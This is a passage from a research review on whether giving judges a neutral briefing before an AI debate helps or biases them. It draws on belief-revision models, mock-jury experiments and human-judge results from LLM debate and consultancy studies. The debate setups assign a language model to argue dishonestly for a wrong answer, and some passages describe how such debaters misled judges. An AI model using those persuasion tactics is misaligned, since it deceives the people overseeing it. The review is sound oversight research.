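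Distortion leads to a different forecast for a long debate. Suppose the two judges from the earlier example judge a debate in which A's debater opens each round. Whenever a judge has a favourite, the judge hears that side's speeches at strength 0.5 and the other side's at 0.3. These figures are invented to illustrate how much a modest distortion can matter.

| Speeches heard | Undecided start, no distortion | Briefed start, no distortion | Gap | Undecided start, distortion | Briefed start, distortion | Gap |
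|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.20 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.420 | 0.492 | 0.07 | 0.490 | 0.595 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.391 | 0.417 | 0.03 | 0.450 | 0.558 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 0.381 | 0.390 | 0.01 | 0.431 | 0.545 | 0.11 |

Without distortion, both judges choose B, and the briefing has almost no influence on the result. With distortion, the gap between the judges stops closing after the first round, so the briefed judge chooses A and the undecided one chooses B, even though both heard the same six speeches.

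The briefed judge keeps leaning towards A here because A's debater speaks first. If B's debater opens, the briefed judge's confidence in A drops to 0.49 after one speech, and the judge starts to favour B. After six speeches, the gap between the judges is only about 0.03. Distortion helps a side only while the judge leans towards it, so a strong early reply could matter more than several later ones.

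An experimenter could tell the two accounts apart by giving judges two, four or six speeches from the same debates. If the briefing's effect on the verdict shrinks as the debate goes on, judges are revising more or less as Hogarth and Einhorn described. If the effect levels off, the briefing is probably changing how they read the speeches. Asking some judges how convincing they found each speech would be a more direct check.

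### What carries over to a briefing that names no answer

Numerical anchoring probably applies least to briefings. A glossary contains no number for the judge to stay close to, and the verdict is a choice between two answers. Anchoring could still matter when a briefing contains figures. A sentence such as "about 80% of published results in this field replicate" might pull a judge's confidence rating towards 80% even when the debate is about an unusual study.

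Recency matters more, although a pure glossary would not cause it, because a neutral definition changes only how strong the speeches seem. Suppose A is right, and B's debater relies on the trick with two senses of "displacement". The undecided judge who hears A's debater first ends at 0.42 and chooses B. If a definition read beforehand cuts the strength of the trick from 0.4 to 0.1, the same judge ends at 0.63 and chooses A. A judge who reads the definition last has already moved to 0.42, and stays there unless they reassess the speech. Under the model, this is a reason to put this kind of briefing first.

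Most briefings would also contain principles or facts that bear on the answer, so even a fair briefing could give judges a slight leaning. That might be enough to distort how they weigh later arguments, since distortion does not need a firm belief to start. Carbone points out that confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence in line with what one already believes, requires a prior belief, while Simon's participants became polarised without one.

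But the same finding means that withholding the briefing does not keep the judge neutral, because an unbriefed judge may come to favour whichever side first speaks persuasively. A well-made briefing should lead the judge towards the truth more often than the first speaker does. If the briefing misleads the judge, however, its greater authority may make the error harder to correct.

A briefing that favours neither side can also influence a judge by suggesting what the dispute is about. Palo Alto University's *Bias in the eye of the beholder* describes the "story model" of jury decisions, in which jurors build a framework from what they learn before a trial, then ignore or misread evidence that does not fit. The early information in that case is pretrial publicity, which is often hostile to the defendant. A page on displacement is much milder, but if the real disagreement concerned something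 the page left out, a judge might assume it was unimportant because it was omitted.

Asking judges for an opinion before the debate is one way to check whether a briefing has created a leaning, but the question could itself change that leaning. Burns and colleagues found that rating an argument reduces its later influence, but *Evaluating the validity of testimony* cites an experiment in which students playing jurors gave a tentative verdict that affected their final one. An early question might therefore weaken or strengthen the briefing's influence, which is another reason to measure the leaning in a separate group of people.

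The case for a briefing assumes that knowledge makes people better judges of arguments, but the evidence for this is mixed and mostly indirect. Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts, in *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, studied how tax professionals changed their views on ambiguous tax questions. The client's preferred answer swayed only the inexperienced professionals, which suggests that knowledge helps people set aside a client's wishes. However, the order of the information affected only the experienced ones. *Recency effects in belief revision* (1994) reports that experience reduced auditors' tendency to give more weight to later information, but Pietsch and Messier describe a later study in which experience did not reduce this tendency when auditors had a lot of information to process.

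Familiarity with a task may help more generally. According to *A Quantum Framework for Probabilistic Inference*, as people get used to a task, their judgements come closer to the ordinary rules of probability, under which the order of information makes no difference. The professionals in these studies had learned through years of practice, whereas a debate judge with a one-page briefing gets the vocabulary and a few principles but no practice in using them against someone who is trying to mislead.

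## Mock-trial experiments on teaching jurors before or after the evidence

Of the people psychologists have studied, jurors are probably in the situation most like a debate judge's. They usually know little about the subject and must choose between two sides that each want a particular verdict. Since at least 1980, researchers have tested whether neutral teaching helps jurors decide, and a few have varied whether the teaching comes before or after the evidence. Most of these experiments are mock trials, in which students or members of the public read a transcript or watch a video and give a verdict with no real consequences.

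### Legal instructions before the evidence

American judges traditionally instruct the jury on the law after the evidence. In *Juror Competence in Civil Trials*, ForsterLee, Horowitz and Bourgeois (1993) tested giving the instructions first. In their mock trial, four plaintiffs sought compensation, and some deserved more than others. Forty-eight adults eligible for jury service each heard one of four versions, in which the evidence was either moderately or highly technical and the instructions came either before or after it. Jurors who heard the instructions first clearly distinguished between the four plaintiffs, while those who heard them afterwards could not tell the stronger claims from the weaker ones.

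The proposed explanation is that early instructions give jurors a framework for sorting evidence as it arrives. A juror who already knows that they must decide whether the defendant's conduct caused the injury can connect relevant testimony to that question and ignore the rest. ForsterLee and her co-authors looked for signs of this in how jurors described the evidence and in a recognition test. Jurors who heard the instructions first included more of the relevant evidence in their accounts of what caused what, and less irrelevant detail and opinion. They were also better at recognising statements from the trial and rejecting statements that nobody had made.

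The sample was small, with 48 people and only about 12 in each version of the trial, and small studies that find an effect tend to exaggerate it. However, every juror assessed all four plaintiffs, so the study collected more data from each juror than most do.

Bourgeois, Horowitz and colleagues (1995), in *Nominal and interactive groups*, compared jurors who received instructions before the evidence, after it, both times or not at all. Among jurors who decided alone, those who heard the instructions first again distinguished between the plaintiffs when awarding damages. Those who heard them only afterwards did not, whether they decided alone or discussed the case in a group. Early instructions and discussion also raised the awards, but this increase favoured the plaintiffs and isn't evidence that jurors ranked them more accurately.

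In their second experiment, early instructions made jurors work through plain-language evidence more systematically, but brought out a bias in favour of the plaintiffs when the evidence was technically difficult. Perhaps a framework helps only people who can understand the evidence they are meant to apply it to, and the others rely on sympathy. This is the closest result in the jury research to a briefing that backfires, and it occurred with the kind of material for which a debate judge would most need a briefing. But legal instructions tell jurors what to look for without explaining the technical evidence. A briefing that explained it might remove the difficulty that led to the bias.

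Early instructions had a smaller effect in real courtrooms. For *Instructing Jurors*, Heuer and Penrod (1989) persuaded Wisconsin courts to assign them at random in 34 civil and 33 criminal trials, then collected questionnaires from 550 jurors, 95 lawyers and 63 judges. The instructions did not improve jurors' recall or reduce their confusion, but they helped jurors follow the legal guidelines when deciding and made them more satisfied with the trial. Jurors in the same trial hear the same evidence, so for most purposes the sample size is closer to the 67 trials than to the 550 jurors. Nobody knew the right verdict in these trials either, so the experiment could not show whether early instructions made verdicts more accurate.

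### Teaching jurors about eyewitnesses

The closest courtroom equivalent to a neutral briefing is testimony from an expert on memory, who can tell jurors what makes witnesses more likely to identify the wrong person without saying whether the witness in the case did so. Legal instructions are less similar because they explain what the jury has to decide rather than the subject itself.

Penrod and Cutler (1989), in *Eyewitness Expert Testimony and Jury Decisionmaking*, first tested how jurors manage without help. They showed 321 students and 129 experienced jurors a 45-minute video of a robbery trial that rested mainly on a shop assistant's identification of the defendant. They varied ten details, such as whether the robber wore a hat and how many days passed before the line-up. Jurors remembered the witnessing conditions with over 90% accuracy, but hardly any of the details affected their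 verdicts. The witness's stated confidence did affect them, with 51% of jurors convicting when she claimed to be 100% confident and 37% when she claimed to be 80% confident. Yet a witness's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.25 across 35 tests.

Both lawyers had stressed the other details in their closing speeches, but this made no difference. An honest debater could likewise point out a relevant fact and achieve little if the judge does not work out what follows from it.

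In the next experiment, 538 students watched versions of the same trial, most of which included an expert. In half of the versions, the witnessing conditions were poor. The robber wore a cap over his hair and pointed a gun at the witness, two weeks passed before the line-up, and the police told her to choose someone without mentioning that the robber might not be there. In the other half, all four conditions were good. The expert always described how memory works and which conditions impair it. In some versions he also gave statistics, including the percentages of correct and false identifications in experiments. In some he scored the witness's identification from 0 to 25 for how likely it was to be correct, giving it a 7 when the conditions were poor and a 20 when they were good.

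This design separates two effects that earlier studies had mixed up. Scepticism means jurors disbelieve eyewitnesses in general, so convictions fall by about the same amount in good and poor conditions. Sensitisation means jurors respond more to the conditions, so the difference in convictions between the two grows. Scepticism corresponds roughly to a change in the criterion and sensitisation to a rise in d′.

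Penrod and Cutler measured the influence of the conditions with a different statistic, d, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. The last column of the table converts d into percentage points, assuming that about half of all jurors convict.

| What jurors heard | Effect of witnessing conditions on verdicts (d) | Approximate difference in convictions |
|---|---|---|
| No expert | 0.20 | 10 points |
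| Description | 0.94 | 43 points |
| Description and statistics | 0.08 | 4 points |
| Description, statistics and an opinion | 0.24 | 12 points |

Plain description made jurors respond far more to the quality of the evidence, and adding statistics removed the benefit. Each value of d comes from comparing two groups of about 54 students, so its margin of error is roughly 0.4 either way. The 0.94 is clearly higher than the other three, which are too close together to rank. The expert's opinion probably did not cause the harm, since Penrod and Cutler counted description with an opinion but no statistics among the forms that most consistently improved decisions. The statistics may have been too much for jurors to take in. They do not seem to have made jurors distrust eyewitnesses, because the form of testimony hardly changed the overall conviction rate.

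Jurors in this experiment showed no sign of scepticism. Averaged over all its forms, the expert's testimony changed their beliefs about the witness and the defendant by less than 0.10 standard deviations. But even the plain description had a side effect. The expert had said that confidence was a weak guide to accuracy, and jurors who heard only the description convicted less often when the witness was more confident (d = −0.29). They apparently took confidence as a sign of inaccuracy. Metales and colleagues saw a similar overcorrection in a language model after warning it about copied reports.

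### Knowing a fact and using it

Jurors already knew that a disguise makes identification harder. Even without the expert, they rated disguises, delays and biased line-up instructions as important, but their verdicts hardly reflected these factors. Penrod and Cutler distinguish knowledge from integration, which is using that knowledge in a decision. They give the example of a beauty pageant judge who sincerely intends to weigh talent, personality and looks equally but gives scores that depend most on looks. The expert did teach jurors some new facts, such as that a visible gun makes identification less reliable, but much of the improvement must have come from getting them to use what they already knew.

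Expert testimony has rarely made jurors more sensitive to the quality of eyewitness evidence. Wise, Sartori and colleagues (2014), in *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error*, cite a count of 12 experiments from before 1995. Expert testimony made jurors more sceptical in 10 of them, but it improved sensitivity in only two of the eight that could test for it. They also describe a 2009 study in which people seemed to understand what an expert told them about confidence and accuracy, yet did not use it when they assessed the witness. Devenport, Stinson and colleagues (2002), in *How Effective Are the Cross-Examination and Expert Testimony Safeguards*, showed 800 mock jurors a trial with three possible faults in the line-up: the choice of other people in it, the instructions to the witness, and the way the police presented it. Expert testimony made jurors more sensitive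 only to faulty instructions.

Instructions from the judge have worked less well. Penrod and Cutler tested the most common American version, which lists factors to consider, and found that it produced neither scepticism nor sensitisation. New Jersey later wrote a much more detailed instruction about how memory can fail and how police can steer a witness. Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015), in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, tested it on 335 people who watched a 35-minute murder trial with either a weak or a strong identification. The odds of conviction were about two and a half times as high with a standard instruction as with the new one, but the new one did not help jurors tell the weak identification from the strong one. That effect may still be welcome when a defendant is innocent, but in a debate experiment it would change how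 readily judges accept a claim without helping them tell strong claims from weak ones.

Nell Pawlenko and her colleagues had better results with a lesson on how to apply the facts. They describe it in *The Interview-Identification-Eyewitness Factor (I-I-Eye) Method for Analyzing Eyewitness Testimony* (The Jury Expert, 2013). Jurors first ask whether the police interviewed the witness properly, then whether the line-up was fair, and only then how good a view the witness had. If the police procedures were badly biased, jurors should assume that the identification is wrong unless they have good reason to believe it, such as strong corroborating evidence.

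In the experiment, 293 students saw 24 slides and then read a 27-page transcript. One group learned the method, a second learned five factors that the US Supreme Court has told courts to consider, and a third learned about jury duty in general. The police followed good practice on 11 points in the strong version of the case and broke it on all 11 in the weak version. The table adds d′ and the criterion, c, calculated from the published conviction rates by counting convictions in the strong case as hits and convictions in the weak case as false alarms.

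| Lesson before the trial | Convicted, strong case | Convicted, weak case | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-I-Eye method | 55% | 16% | 1.12 | 0.43 |
| Supreme Court's five factors | 27% | 36% | −0.25 | 0.49 |
| Jury duty | 30% | 30% | 0.00 | 0.52 |

Students who learned the method could tell strong cases from weak ones, and they were about as ready to convict overall as the other two groups. They had the lesson before the evidence, so early teaching can make people better at judging evidence without biasing them towards one verdict. The size of the benefit is uncertain because each group had only about 49 students. Compared with the lesson on jury duty, the method widened the gap in conviction rates between strong and weak cases by 39 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 25 points.

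Like a debate briefing, the lesson on the Supreme Court's five factors was neutral background from an authoritative source. It covered the witness's view, attention, earlier description and confidence, and the delay before the line-up. These factors hardly differed between the two transcripts, so students who had learned them carefully were focusing on the wrong details. A debate briefing can fail in the same way if its writer misjudges which issues will decide the dispute.

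By the same reasoning, the I-I-Eye lesson had an advantage because it stressed interviews and line-ups, where all 11 differences were. The researchers edited the transcripts so that they would not favour the method, and the slides also covered matters that never came up, such as identifying someone of another race. But one of the researchers, Richard Wise, had invented the method. *Improving the evaluation of eyewitness evidence in legal decision‐making* (Saraiva, Bertoldo and colleagues, 2022), a test by outsiders, was less favourable. In its two experiments, with 324 and 322 people, the method helped participants recognise strong cases but did little when the evidence was weak, and adding an active exercise did not improve it.

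The New Jersey instruction and the I-I-Eye method both dealt with police procedure, but the instruction made people sceptical, while the method made them better at telling strong evidence from weak. One possible reason is that the I-I-Eye slides showed good practice next to bad, with open questions beside leading ones, so students learned what trustworthy evidence looks like as well as what to distrust. A long list of ways memory fails gives a reader reasons to doubt any witness. The method's fixed order of steps may also have helped. In a later experiment on the same method, ordinary expert testimony taught people the relevant facts without changing their verdicts, whereas testimony that also explained how to use those facts led to more convictions in the strong case than in the weak one.

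Opinions differ on how much explanation people need. Helm (2021), in *Evaluating witness testimony*, argues that a judge's bare statement of research findings will not override jurors' own intuitions about memory, which can be far from the science. In one survey she cites, 81% of memory experts but only 30% of laypeople agreed that witnesses sometimes pick out someone they have seen in a different setting. In her own test with 411 mock jurors, a fuller "training" direction did more than a basic one to change what jurors knew and to help them apply it. *Keep It Simple*, which reports three experiments, found that an eyewitness expert's simple directive about when to trust a witness's confidence helped people more than part of a detailed set of legal instructions did. The two results are compatible if explanations help by teaching people what to do with a fact. For the ice-cube debate, that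 would mean following the definition of "displacement" with a sentence such as "check whether a speaker is counting the ice alone or the ice with its air".

### When the expert belongs to neither side

The expert in the 538-student experiment worked for the defence. Under hostile cross-examination, he had to admit that he was being paid and had only ever testified for defendants. Testimony from an expert without a side worked worse when Penrod and Cutler tested it with another 290 students, although one might expect neutrality to help. A briefing would also come from someone without a side.

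One version of the trial used the same footage of the expert's answers as the defence version, but the judge introduced him as the court's own expert and asked all the questions. The conviction rate was 30%, compared with 57% when there was no expert, but jurors paid no more attention to the witnessing conditions than jurors who heard no expert. When the defence's expert gave the same answers, jurors did not become significantly more sceptical. The best results came when the prosecution hired an expert to attack the defence's expert. Convictions fell to 42%, and only this group became significantly more sensitive to the witnessing conditions.

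Penrod and Cutler suggest that jurors saw the defence's expert as another witness, so they weighed his testimony with the rest and connected his points to the evidence. They suggest that the court's expert stood apart from the other witnesses, so jurors treated his testimony as a separate reason for doubt. When both sides called experts, jurors may have thought that the identification must be important if each side had paid someone to argue about it.

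These explanations were made after the fact, and the experiment was small. It split 290 students between six kinds of advice, or about 24 for each kind in good witnessing conditions and 24 in poor. That is enough to detect a fall from 57% to 30%, but a court expert could have improved sensitivity by a useful amount without the researchers detecting it. The defence's expert did not significantly improve sensitivity in this experiment either, although in three of four tests his effect was at least as large as in the bigger study.

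Two other experiments found mixed evidence on how much authority a neutral expert has. In *Of Juries and Court-Appointed Experts*, Brekke, Enko and colleagues (1991) showed 686 registered voters a re-enacted rape trial with an expert on either rape trauma syndrome or lie detectors. The voters gave a court-appointed expert no more weight than one hired by a party. But those who deliberated in juries responded less to the content of the court-appointed expert's testimony, such as whether it was one-sided or balanced. That fits the idea that people engage less closely with a neutral source.

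In Cooper and Hall's *Reaction of mock jurors to testimony of a court appointed expert* (2000), the court's expert took a side in a case about a car accident injury, in which each party also had its own medical expert. Jurors sided with the court's expert in every version except when he favoured a company over an individual. Cooper and Hall interpret this as a mental shortcut in which people follow a source because of who it is. The result shows that a briefing could easily decide a debate if an opinion on the answer slipped into it, at least when the judge has no strong sympathies.

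### The same lesson early or late

Two teams have tested whether a memory expert's testimony makes jurors more sceptical when it comes before the evidence or after it, and their results conflict. In Leippe, Eisenstadt and colleagues' *Timing of eyewitness expert testimony, jurors' need for cognition, and case strength* (2004), students read a murder-trial transcript with testimony from a court-appointed expert before the evidence, after it, or not at all. The expert lowered their belief in the witness and in the defendant's guilt only when the testimony came after the evidence and the judge then reminded them of it. This happened whether the case was moderately weak or moderately strong, so the expert seems to have made them more sceptical overall.

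In *The Timing of Expert Testimony on Juror Assessments of Eyewitness Reliability* (2026), Mulingbayan and colleagues expected early testimony to improve jurors' sensitivity. Their 431 participants read a transcript in which an expert testified before the eyewitness, after the eyewitness, or not at all, and the line-up was either fair or unfair. Jurors who read expert testimony responded more to the fairness of the line-up than those who did not, but placing the testimony before the eyewitness did not increase this effect. Jurors who read it early were more sceptical of the witness than those who read it late, and they gave lower ratings of guilt whether or not the line-up was fair.

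Mulingbayan and colleagues found that the teaching improved jurors' judgement (a presence effect on sensitivity) and that giving it first also pushed them towards one verdict (a timing effect on the criterion). This is the most direct human evidence on when to brief a judge, and it supports both halves of the original worry. Early teaching did not make the later evidence useless, since jurors who read the expert first still took account of the line-up.

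The two studies may disagree because "early" meant different things. Leippe's students read the expert's testimony before all the evidence, so it may have faded from memory before they could apply it to the eyewitness. That would fit the finding that early testimony had no effect, although the judge's reminder did not make it effective. Mulingbayan's participants read the expert's testimony before the eyewitness's, so the warning was fresh when they needed it. A debate judge who reads a briefing and then a few short speeches is more like Mulingbayan's participants, though an early briefing might still fade in a very long debate.

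In a third experiment on timing, *Inoculation in the Courtroom* (2026), 250 Australians followed the trial of a man accused of raping an acquaintance. Some received a judge's direction that rape victims do not always resist, either before the complainant's cross-examination, during it, after it, or both before and after. The rest received no direction. Timing had no significant effect on verdicts or on how far jurors believed the complainant, but with about 50 people per group, only a difference of around 20 points between two conviction rates would stand out from chance. Jurors' existing beliefs about rape did predict their verdicts. A neutral correction may do little to move people with firm views, whenever it is given, and the same could be true of a debate judge with a confident but wrong idea of how floating objects behave.

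### Why the findings conflict

Part of the conflict is probably statistical. Researchers can detect scepticism by comparing two averages, but to detect sensitisation they have to measure how much each group responded to the quality of the evidence and then compare those responses. With groups of equal size, this doubles the margin of error. If the six groups in Mulingbayan's study were equal, it could measure the effect of early testimony on guilt ratings to within about 0.23 standard deviations, but the effect on sensitivity only to within about 0.46. Early testimony might therefore have made jurors moderately better or worse at using the line-up evidence without the study detecting it. The larger margin of error must also explain why some of the old experiments found scepticism but no sensitisation.

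The studies also differed in what they could detect. The Australian study varied the directions but not the strength of the case, so it could have found a shift but not a change in sensitivity. ForsterLee and her co-authors came closer to measuring sensitivity by testing whether jurors could rank four plaintiffs.

The experiments therefore disagree about whether teaching jurors first makes them more discriminating. Early legal instructions had this effect in the two compensation experiments, but early testimony from a memory expert did not in Mulingbayan's. The difference in the jurors' tasks may explain this. Jurors who hear evidence about four plaintiffs without knowing the legal test have a lot to remember and can't tell which parts matter. Instructions given at the end can't bring back details they have already forgotten. In an eyewitness trial, jurors know from the start that the question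 is whether the witness picked the right person. Penrod and Cutler's jurors also remembered nearly all the details, so they could still apply a lesson that came late.

If that is right, reading a briefing first should help most in long debates where the judge cannot tell at the start which points will decide the argument. It should help less in a debate of a few hundred words that the judge can reread. The bias that Bourgeois and colleagues found with technical evidence complicates this prediction, since long debates on unfamiliar subjects are likely to be technical.

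### From jurors to debate judges

Researchers know the right answer in a debate experiment, but a mock trial has no right verdict because the crime is fictional. A juror who convicts when witnessing conditions were poor has not made a mistake that anyone can check. The juror has only given those conditions less weight than researchers think they deserve. "Sensitivity" in this research therefore means agreement with the experts' view of what makes evidence good. If that view were wrong, a lesson could raise sensitivity while making jurors less accurate. Experts' advice on witness confidence has become more precise. Penrod and Cutler's expert described confidence as a poor guide in general, while *Keep It Simple* distinguishes confidence straight after an identification from confidence expressed months later in court.

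Scepticism also works differently in a debate. A juror who distrusts the main prosecution witness will tend to acquit, since the prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. A debate judge who becomes more suspicious of both debaters has no such default and must still pick one of two answers. That suspicion would mostly lower the judge's confidence. It would shift the verdict only if it fell more heavily on one side, as might happen if the briefing warned against a kind of argument that only one debater used. The fall from 57% to 30% with a court-appointed expert is therefore a poor guide to how far a briefing would shift verdicts in a debate.

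It is a better guide to consultancy, where the judge can reject the answer. A briefing about common errors could easily make the judge reject more answers, both right and wrong. An experiment that gave briefings in both procedures might then find that the briefings changed verdicts more in consultancy than in debate, for reasons unrelated to how much the judge had learned.

Finally, most of the lessons that worked were tailored to the case. Penrod and Cutler's expert had read the case documents, and he discussed disguises only in the versions where the robber wore one. Pawlenko's slides focused on the part of the investigation that the researchers had varied. The writer of a briefing cannot tailor it to a dispute that has not happened yet, so an ordinary briefing would probably be less useful than these lessons.

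## What human judges in debate experiments knew beforehand and how accurate they were

Unlike mock trials, debate experiments use questions with known right answers, so researchers can count the judges' mistakes. None of the experiments below gave a briefing to some judges and withheld it from others. But the judges differed in what they had read and believed before the first speech, and most of the researchers recorded these differences.

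### Judges who had not read the story

Two early experiments found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long text wrote a convincing argument for the right answer to a question about it and another for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole text then chose between the two answers, and the arguments did not make them more accurate. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, and judges still did about as well without arguments as with them.

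These judges could look at the text for 90 seconds, so they knew something about it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* suggests that they may have learned more from skimming than from the arguments, and so paid the arguments little attention. If so, neutral background can make judges pay less attention to a debate without biasing them towards either answer. Showing this would require a second group of judges who never saw the text.

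Parrish and colleagues found that judges did become more accurate when they received extracts that people had chosen from the text. Of the experiments here, this comes closest to measuring a presence effect, but an extract, unlike a glossary, can contain the answer to the question.

Michael and colleagues hid the text completely from judges. Nineteen people, most of them from New York University's student debating team, took turns as debaters and judges. Before either debater had written anything, the judge read a question about a science-fiction story with two possible answers and gave a probability for each. In 91% of the debates, that first probability was between 45% and 55%, so the judges had almost no opinion to be anchored to. They reached 84% accuracy after debates, compared with 74% after consultancy. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, accuracy was 78% after debates and 80% after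 consultancy, which is not a significant difference.

The judges could end a debate whenever they liked, and each extra round slightly lowered their score. They chose the wrong answer in about 24 debates. In six of these, the judge stopped after one round. In two more, the judge changed sides and stopped at once, before anyone could reply to the argument that had changed their mind. In seven, the dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition. A briefing might help with false intuitions, but it might also make judges feel ready to decide sooner. Fixing the number of rounds would prevent judges from ending debates early, but they could still stop paying attention.

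For *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and his co-authors trained human judges over several weeks and kept the 21 who agreed most with one another and explained their decisions best. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Those who read a debate between two copies of GPT-4 Turbo, but not the story the question was about, were right 88% of the time, compared with 78% for those in consultancy.

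Khan and colleagues took their accuracy figure for people who had read the whole story, 89%, from an earlier study that used a wider set of questions. Khan's team kept only the questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly, so they expected readers to score higher than 89% on them. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that judges who see a debate are as accurate as people who read the story.

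A glossary would probably have added little to either experiment. The judges didn't know the plot of a short story, which takes no special vocabulary to follow, and both teams let debaters show judges quotations that software had checked against the text. Khan's team also found that letting judges question the debaters did not change their accuracy, so unexplained terms probably did not limit it. Judges in that team's debates erred most often because the honest debater argued weakly, usually as a result of choosing poor quotations.

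### Judges sorted by their views on COVID-19

Michael and his co-authors noted that they had not tested judges with strong opinions. Rahman and his co-authors did so in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They surveyed 650 people in the United States and selected 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that masks and vaccines did not work. Each judge read a claim, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones, said whether it was true, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The judges then read three rounds of argument between two copies of GPT-4o, could ask questions, and answered again. In the consultancy sessions, a single copy argued for a randomly chosen side instead.

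| Judges | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Correct before consultancy | Correct after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The abstract gives debate's benefit as 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, but these figures compare accuracy after debate with accuracy after consultancy. Compared with the judges' own first answers, debate added 6.9 points for mainstream judges and 7.0 for sceptics, so it helped both groups about equally. The 15.2-point difference is large mainly because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate. The 4.7-point difference is not statistically significant according to the main text (p = 0.2). A figure caption gives p < 0.01, but the number of sessions, a little over 200 for each procedure, is consistent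 with the main text's value.

Even debate's lead over consultancy may be partly due to the choice of judges. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore a stronger group with more practice. This is less of a problem for the gain from first answer to last, which compares the same people in the same sessions.

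A judge's general view of the pandemic hardly affected how many claims they got right at first. Among judges who started out wrong, debate corrected the more confident ones less often. It corrected 62% of those with confidence below 40, 50% of those between 40 and 70, and 33% of those above 70. An ideal judge with good reasons for an opinion should also be harder to persuade, so this pattern is not necessarily a bias.

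But the judges' reasons do not seem to have been good. Rahman's team assessed their confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. The judges' score went from 0.272 to 0.231 after debate, and from 0.266 to 0.335 after consultancy. Some people may have used the low end of the scale to mean "unsure" instead of "probably wrong", which would make the scores look worse than they should. Even so, the judges who resisted correction most were apparently not justified in their confidence. A briefing that made judges surer without making them better informed would probably also make them resist correction.

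### Judges with a false belief about the subject

Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, including nuclear fusion, exascale computers and mirror molecules. Participants first picked one of two general statements about a topic, for example that humans have or have not built supersonic aircraft. They then picked one of two specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded research into them, and rated their confidence. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the specific statements, and participants chose again.

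The general statements contained short definitions. Both versions of the one on exascale computing explain that the term refers to supercomputers capable of a billion billion calculations per second, and both versions of the one on mirror molecules explain left-handed and right-handed forms. All the judges on those topics had therefore read definitions before the first speech, so the experiment can't show whether the definitions helped. Definitions can also easily take on a slant. The false version of the mirror-molecule statement gives the same facts as the true one but refers to "so-called" mirror molecules and says what they are "supposed to be".

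In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). In consultancy, accuracy changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%, but judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73. The study had 507 participants, but only 92 were in the main debate condition and 80 in consultancy. The debate judges happened to start below chance, which left them more room to improve. Final accuracy was about nine points higher after debate than after consultancy, with a margin of error of about 15 points.

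Adding two other groups gives a firmer estimate. Both gave a verdict after the debate, before discussing it with other people or language models, and their gains were smaller, at 11.0 and 3.8 points. The table combines all three groups, using counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Procedure | Judge's general belief | Judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | True | 181 | 65% | 70% |
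| Debate | False | 143 | 28% | 44% |
| Debate | All | 324 | 48% | 59% |
| Consultancy | True | 48 | 60% | 58% |
| Consultancy | False | 32 | 38% | 34% |
| Consultancy | All | 80 | 51% | 49% |

Debate raised accuracy by about ten points: 58 judges switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and 25 switched the other way. Judges who started with a false belief gained the most, but they still ended up wrong more often than right. The accuracy gap between them and the other judges narrowed from 37 points to 26.

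Signal detection theory can separate how well judges could tell whether their general belief led to the right answer (d′) from how far they leaned towards that belief (c). Before the debate, judges whose belief was true picked the answer that fitted it 65% of the time, and judges whose belief was false did so 72% of the time, which gives a d′ of −0.21 and a c of −0.48. After the debate, the rates were 70% and 56%, which gives a d′ of 0.38 and a c of −0.34. The judges clearly became better at telling when their belief had led them to the wrong answer. They leaned towards their belief only slightly less than before, and that change could be due to chance.

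If a briefing gave judges a similar lean, a three-round debate might leave much of it in place, even if the judges learned something from the debate. The comparison is loose because nobody assigned these beliefs at random. People who know that fusion reactors have worked in laboratories probably know more about fusion in general, and a belief someone has held for years may be harder to shift than one they have just got from a briefing.

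Adding more judges would not necessarily cancel such a lean. Carro's team formed groups of three people who had read the same debate and took a majority vote. Groups in which most members held the true general belief rose from 67% to 83% accuracy, and groups in which most held the false one rose from 19% to 42%. A vote removes errors that differ from judge to judge, but judges who have all read the same briefing may share an error, which a vote would preserve. Discussing the debate in small groups did not help either, as accuracy was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it.

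Less confident judges gained more from debate, as they did in the COVID-19 experiment. The difference was about four points at every cutoff the researchers used between low and high confidence, but it was never statistically significant (p > 0.15).

In one of the supersonic debates, the honest debater mentioned that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The opponent, writing at the same time, argued that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. Any fair briefing on supersonic flight would mention Concorde, and that would have nearly settled the question before the debate began. In a case like this, a briefing that fixes the judge's opinion early does no harm, because the opinion is right.

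Carro's team also tested whether judges learned more from a debate than the answer to the question debated. Another 89 people read a debate on one specific statement and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58% of the time, about as often as judges who answered the question they had seen debated. With so few people, though, this was not reliably better than guessing. If the result holds up, debaters can teach a judge some of what a briefing is supposed to provide.

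### Judges who saw an answer first

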